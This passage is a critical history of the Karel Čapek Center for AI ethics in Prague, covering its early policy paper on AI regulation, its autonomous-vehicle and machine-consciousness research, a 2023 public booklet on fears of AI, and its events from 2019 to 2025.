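The Academy publicised the interview eleven days later. Pohl and Růžičková wrote that the centre was "quickly gaining a reputation of a foremost European institution" in technology ethics. As evidence, they cited coverage in *Forbes*, which had called the centre "a new hope in Prague" and praised it for "immediately convening important meetings" on the ethics of AI and robots. They did not say who had conducted the interview.

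Lin was already a member by then. The centre named him as one in *Etická pravidla regulace AI*. The paper discusses an EU draft dated 18 December 2018 and refers to conferences planned for June 2019, so it was written between those dates. It gives Lin as its example of the international cooperation that had made the conferences possible. The meetings Lin praised in *Forbes* probably included these conferences, which the centre credited partly to its links with people like him.

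Lin had also told Černý, in an interview for the centre's website, that he was excited about its creation and expected it to "help energize the field". He may well have been sincere, and his expertise makes his opinion valuable. But the *Forbes* article was a member's endorsement, and the Academy presented it as outside recognition. The article shows that the centre could reach an international audience within a year of its founding, but it is poor evidence of the centre's reputation among non-members.

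## What the members have done together

*Etická pravidla regulace AI*, a policy paper from the centre's first months, is the fullest early statement of the centre's views. CEVAST says that when it wrote the paper, the Czech Republic had neither a first draft of AI guidelines nor an expert commission to write them.

The centre started from "trustworthy AI", a term from the EU's draft guidelines. A trustworthy system respects human rights and ethical principles, is subject to regulation, and is technically robust. The centre expected that meeting these conditions would prevent moral panic and public rejection of AI. It then compared two ethical theories that could guide the rules.

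### Consequences or duties

Consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. The centre's example is an autonomous vehicle facing a possible collision. The vehicle lists its options, such as turning left or right, driving on or braking hard. It predicts the consequences of each option, estimates the total harm, and carries out the least harmful one. Since it may have to weigh a damaged car against an injury, or an injury against a death, it needs a way to compare different kinds of harm.

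A consequentialist robot has only one rule, to bring about the most utility, so it does not have to interpret norms that can conflict. If a medical robot instead had to minimise suffering, respect the patient's wishes and never kill, it could not follow all three norms when a patient whose pain nothing can relieve keeps asking to die.

The centre rejected consequentialism as a general basis for regulating AI because people disagree about whether "utility" means happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, and because a machine would have to measure how much utility each action produces. It saw more use for consequentialism where a machine has few options and can simply minimise harm, as in vehicle control.

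Deontology judges actions by general norms, which impose duties to do some things and not to do others. In the centre's example, a robot could save five dying patients by taking the organs of one healthy person. That would maximise utility, but a deontological robot would classify it as murder and refuse. The centre preferred this approach because it fits better with international human rights agreements. It based its norms on five principles:

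| Principle | What it requires of AI |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | Actively promote the welfare of individuals and society |
| Non-maleficence | Cause no physical or psychological harm to people |
| Autonomy | Do not deceive people or restrict their informed choices |
| Fairness | Do not discriminate, and allow fair access to AI's benefits |
| Transparency | Remain controllable and, at least in outline, understandable to everyone |

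Fairness requires considering everyone, not giving everyone an equal share. A hospital with a single surgical robot cannot use it on every patient, but it must fairly consider all those waiting for that operation. The first four principles closely match the standard principles of medical ethics, Černý's earlier field. The centre regarded transparency as specific to AI.

The centre had counted conflicts between norms as a point in favour of consequentialism, but it never explained how a deontological machine should resolve them. In the case of the dying patient, autonomy conflicts with non-maleficence. Both are among the five principles, and the centre did not rank them.

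It conceded that the principles were only a first step, especially where AI has to distribute harm or scarce resources. For vehicles in a collision, it expected the final solution to combine deontological requirements with consequentialist reasoning. This is sensible but leaves open which harms a vehicle may trade off against each other.

### Requests to the state

The centre also set out what it wanted from the state. In the short term, it asked for:

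- an expert ethics group at a ministry, most likely Industry and Trade, with the centre chosen to assemble it
- a directive on the research, development and use of AI
- a website to teach the public about AI's benefits and safety, or support for an existing site such as the centre's own

In the medium term, it proposed doctoral programmes in AI ethics, which the three Academy institutes could support, and certified courses for companies and research organisations. Its long-term goals included building ethical rules into AI systems, keeping records of their decisions so that people could correct mistakes, and setting clear rules on liability. It also proposed binding national guidelines, and ethics committees at national and company level.

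Several of these requests would have brought work to the centre or its founders. That was hard to avoid because the field had so few Czech specialists, but it means the paper is partly a bid for a public role.

The closest known match to the proposed expert group is the Ministry of Transport's ethics commission, which Černý chaired. He and other members gained advisory roles as individuals, but there is no sign that a ministry asked the centre itself to assemble a group. Binding rules came from the EU's AI Act rather than a Czech directive.

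The centre did create another website for the public, "Century of Robots", which has sections for articles, links and downloads. Centrum Karla Čapka dates it to 2021, the centenary of the first performance of *R.U.R.* The site credits no ministry, so it was probably an Academy project rather than a response to the request.

### Autonomous vehicles

The centre's best-documented joint work is on autonomous vehicles. On 27 and 28 June 2019 it held a workshop at the Villa Lanna in Prague with the University of Haifa's philosophy department and Lin's research group at California Polytechnic State University. The organisers issued an open call for papers, according to the Karel Čapek Center's *Events*.

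They called the workshop "Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: Beyond the Trolley Problem". The trolley problem is a thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. It resembles the collision cases in the policy paper. The centre's research also covered other ethical questions about autonomous vehicles, such as their effects on human autonomy, the safety of other road users, and fair access to the technology.

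The book *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond* followed in September 2022. Two of its editors, Černý and Hříbek, also wrote chapters, as did Novotný, according to the Karel Čapek Center's *Research*. The book was planned before the workshop, which had almost the same title; CEVAST had already mentioned a planned volume with Oxford University Press in the policy paper. The workshop probably helped the editors find contributors and discuss drafts.

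The members who edited the book or wrote chapters for it are all philosophers, so the book is better evidence of the centre's international links than of cooperation between its disciplines.

### The research programme

In about autumn 2020, the Karel Čapek Center listed seven topics on which its members had done research or public outreach since its founding:

| Topic | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Ethical principles, human autonomy, safety and access |
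| AI, surveillance and security | The law of emerging technologies |
| Machine consciousness | A minimal form of consciousness for intelligent machines |
| Robot sex | A survey of people's preferences, and alternatives to humanoid designs |
| Other minds | A survey of how lay people think about robot and other non-human minds |
| Transhumanism | Lay people's ideas about enhancing cognitive and moral traits |
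| Industrial design | Work with the School of Applied Arts in Prague on futuristic weapons and sex robots |

Three of the topics concern what ordinary people think or prefer. This suits the members who practise experimental philosophy and matches the policy paper's call for research into moral intuitions. Kathryn Francis, a psychologist from the University of Bradford, lectured at the Institute of State and Law in November 2019 on using immersive technology to measure morality. Kopecký and colleagues have published an experimental study in the journal *AI and Society*.

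Biomedicine is almost absent from the members' joint programme, although the founders named it as one of the centre's three fields. Human enhancement is the only related topic, and the genetic modification of plants and animals does not appear. Members such as Černý continued to work on medical ethics, but apparently not as part of this programme.

The topics with the clearest published results are autonomous vehicles, with the Oxford book, and machine consciousness.

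### Minimal machine consciousness

The centre first took up machine consciousness for a general audience in January 2019, when Hříbek appeared in the first episode of Zvěd, a YouTube channel run by the Academy, to discuss whether robots can be conscious. According to the centre, the episode starts with neurons and goes on to the theories of the philosophers Frank Jackson, David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett.

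Wiedermann approached the question as a computer scientist. In *Finite State Machines with Feedback* (2019), he and Jan van Leeuwen defined "minimal machine consciousness" for an abstract machine that has a finite number of states and receives feedback.

They soon applied the idea to engineering. In *Towards Minimally Conscious Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2020) argued that designers should guarantee this kind of consciousness in systems where computers control physical machinery. One of their examples was Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018 after faulty sensor data led the aircraft's software to repeatedly push the nose down. In the conference version, they described the requirement as operating "with full awareness" (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2021).

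The idea is clearest in a Czech paper from 2025, where Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, in *O mimolidském vědomí* ("On Non-Human Consciousness"), set out a mathematical model. An agent is any living or artificial system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. At each step *t* it registers a situation *s<sub>t</sub>* and produces a behaviour *b<sub>t</sub>*, and the pair is an interaction, *i<sub>t</sub>*. The agent's next behaviour is

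*b<sub>t+1</sub>* = Ψ(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*, *i<sub>0</sub>*, *i<sub>1</sub>*, …, *i<sub>t</sub>*)

The agent's next action depends on its present situation and its whole history. The function Ψ, which turns these into behaviour, is the core of the agent's consciousness. The situation includes signals from ordinary sensors and from software that monitors the agent's own inner workings for patterns over time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call these patterns "moods".

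They define a subjective experience by its function, as the changes an event causes inside an agent that affect its later actions. An autonomous vehicle, for example, can experience a safe distance from the car in front. On their account, bats, sunflowers and weather stations also count as conscious.

In general, no algorithm can compute Ψ, so most agents have to learn what to do. But if an agent's behaviour depends on a fixed number of past situations, a table listing the right action for every situation would be enough in principle.

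Wiedermann and van Leeuwen cite aphantasia, a condition in which people have little or no ability to form mental images, to support their definition. Such people still perceive, think and act, so mental imagery cannot be essential to consciousness. But this does not show that felt experience is inessential, since people with aphantasia still feel pain and see colours.

The definition may be useful to engineers, because they can specify how a vehicle should respond to its sensors and its history. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a machine can suffer. It is also so broad that calling a weather station conscious means little more than that it responds to its surroundings in light of its past.

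Wiedermann gave the centre as an affiliation on both the 2020 and 2025 papers. The 2025 paper acknowledges support from the Technology Agency and from the Strategy AV21 programme "Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence". The acknowledgement covers only that paper, though the programme may also have paid for other work at the centre.

### Should people fear AI?

The Karel Čapek Center's 2023 booklet for the general public, *Máme se bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?"), is the best example of the disciplines working together. Ten of its eleven authors are internal members: five philosophers, two lawyers, two computer scientists and Procházka, who covers critical thinking. The eleventh, František Hakl, works on neural networks. Nobody from the Faculty of Science took part. The booklet explains how neural networks learn and then discusses existential risk, ethics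 and law.

The authors thought that fears of AI were exaggerated. They summarised the argument for existential risk, meaning human extinction or irreversible decline, in five steps. People create a general AI that can solve the same range of problems as a human, and they tell it to improve itself. It soon becomes superintelligent, then keeps improving, until machines are beyond human understanding and control.

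Members of the center replied that general AI was possible but not remotely close, and that language models did not understand what they wrote. To support the second point, they used John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a manual. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. The members saw GPT-4 as a huge Chinese room that had learned its own manual from data.

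Their estimate of how far away general AI was has aged badly, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2023. The Chinese room is also a weak reply to the argument about risk. If, as they themselves noted, a superintelligence could be dangerous without human-like awareness, hostile intentions or an instinct for self-preservation, then its lack of understanding would not make it safe.

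Wiedermann, who co-wrote the booklet, has also taken a different view of what counts as a mind. In *Lesk, bída, a úskalí umělé inteligence* (2021), slides for an open day, he credited the Israeli missile-defence system Iron Dome with "machine consciousness" but called GPT-3 an enormously improved system for filling in missing words. In his 2025 paper with van Leeuwen, a table of actions can be the core of a simple agent's consciousness. Such a table closely resembles the manual in the Chinese room, which the booklet presents as a sign that understanding is missing.

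The centre's 2019 policy paper listed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, first among leading figures in AI ethics. In 2023, however, the centre's members presented him as probably the best-known supporter of a claim they rejected. They called worries about general AI premature and a distraction from present problems.

One of those problems was the difficulty of explaining or appealing against decisions by systems that nobody fully understands. The authors also discussed COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that they described as unfair to African Americans, and autonomous vehicles that may be worse at recognising people who are not white. They listed privacy, misuse of data, discrimination and liability as legal problems. They repeatedly blamed people rather than AI, and called for "algorithmic literacy", the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly,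 critically and morally.

### Events from 2019 to 2025

The table combines the dated events from the Karel Čapek Center's *Events* and *News* pages with a seminar that CETE-P announced.

| Date | Event | The centre's part |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 June 2019 | "Future Minds", a workshop on the metaphysics and ethics of AI | Held with the Ernst Mach Workshop of the Institute of Philosophy |
| 25 June 2019 | Mini-workshop on AI and robotics | Organiser |
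| 27–28 June 2019 | "Autonomous Vehicle Ethics" | Organiser with two foreign partners |
| 29 November 2019 | Lecture by Kathryn Francis | Probably organiser |
| 21 November 2021 | "Does Robot Have a Soul?", an online symposium at the Miraikan museum in Tokyo | Organiser, at the invitation of the Czech Center, Tokyo |
| 10 November 2023 | Lecture by Patrick Lin | Probably organiser |
| 11 March 2024 | "Will Machines Rule the World?", a conference | Organiser |
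| 14 May 2025 | Launch of *Communicative AI* by David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh | Advertised it |
| 15 September 2025 | Seminar with Shannon Vallor | Paid part of the cost |
| 16 September 2025 | Public lecture by Shannon Vallor | Coordinated with CETE-P and helped to fund it |

Lin spoke at the Institute of State and Law, and the centre named no co-organiser, so the lecture was probably the centre's own event rather than CETE-P's.

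The 2024 conference was about *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the philosopher Barry Smith and the mathematician Jobst Landgrebe. The centre called the book controversial and announced both authors as keynote speakers. The subject fits the doubts about general AI in the previous year's booklet.

The centre organised its own workshops in 2019, but by 2025 its role had changed. CETE-P, which the Karel Čapek Center's *The AI Mirror* (2025) calls a "sister institution", launched the Vallor lecture. The centre helped to pay for the seminar the day before, CETE-P's *Immanent and Intimate Technologies* (2025).

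Vallor's lecture compared AI tools to mirrors that reproduce patterns from past data. In its announcement, CETE-P described her view that these tools are "inherently conservative and thought-narrowing". The booklet had also traced biased results to human data, but Vallor is more critical of the tools themselves.

There is little sign of new joint activity in 2026. In June, the newest items on the Karel Čapek Center's home page were the book launch of May 2025 and the Vallor lecture. In the autumn, the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences listed ten events between 15 October and 12 November. CETE-P organised or co-organised three, and the centre was not named as an organiser of any. That list covers only four weeks at one of the four partners, so it is weak evidence that the centre has stopped holding events.
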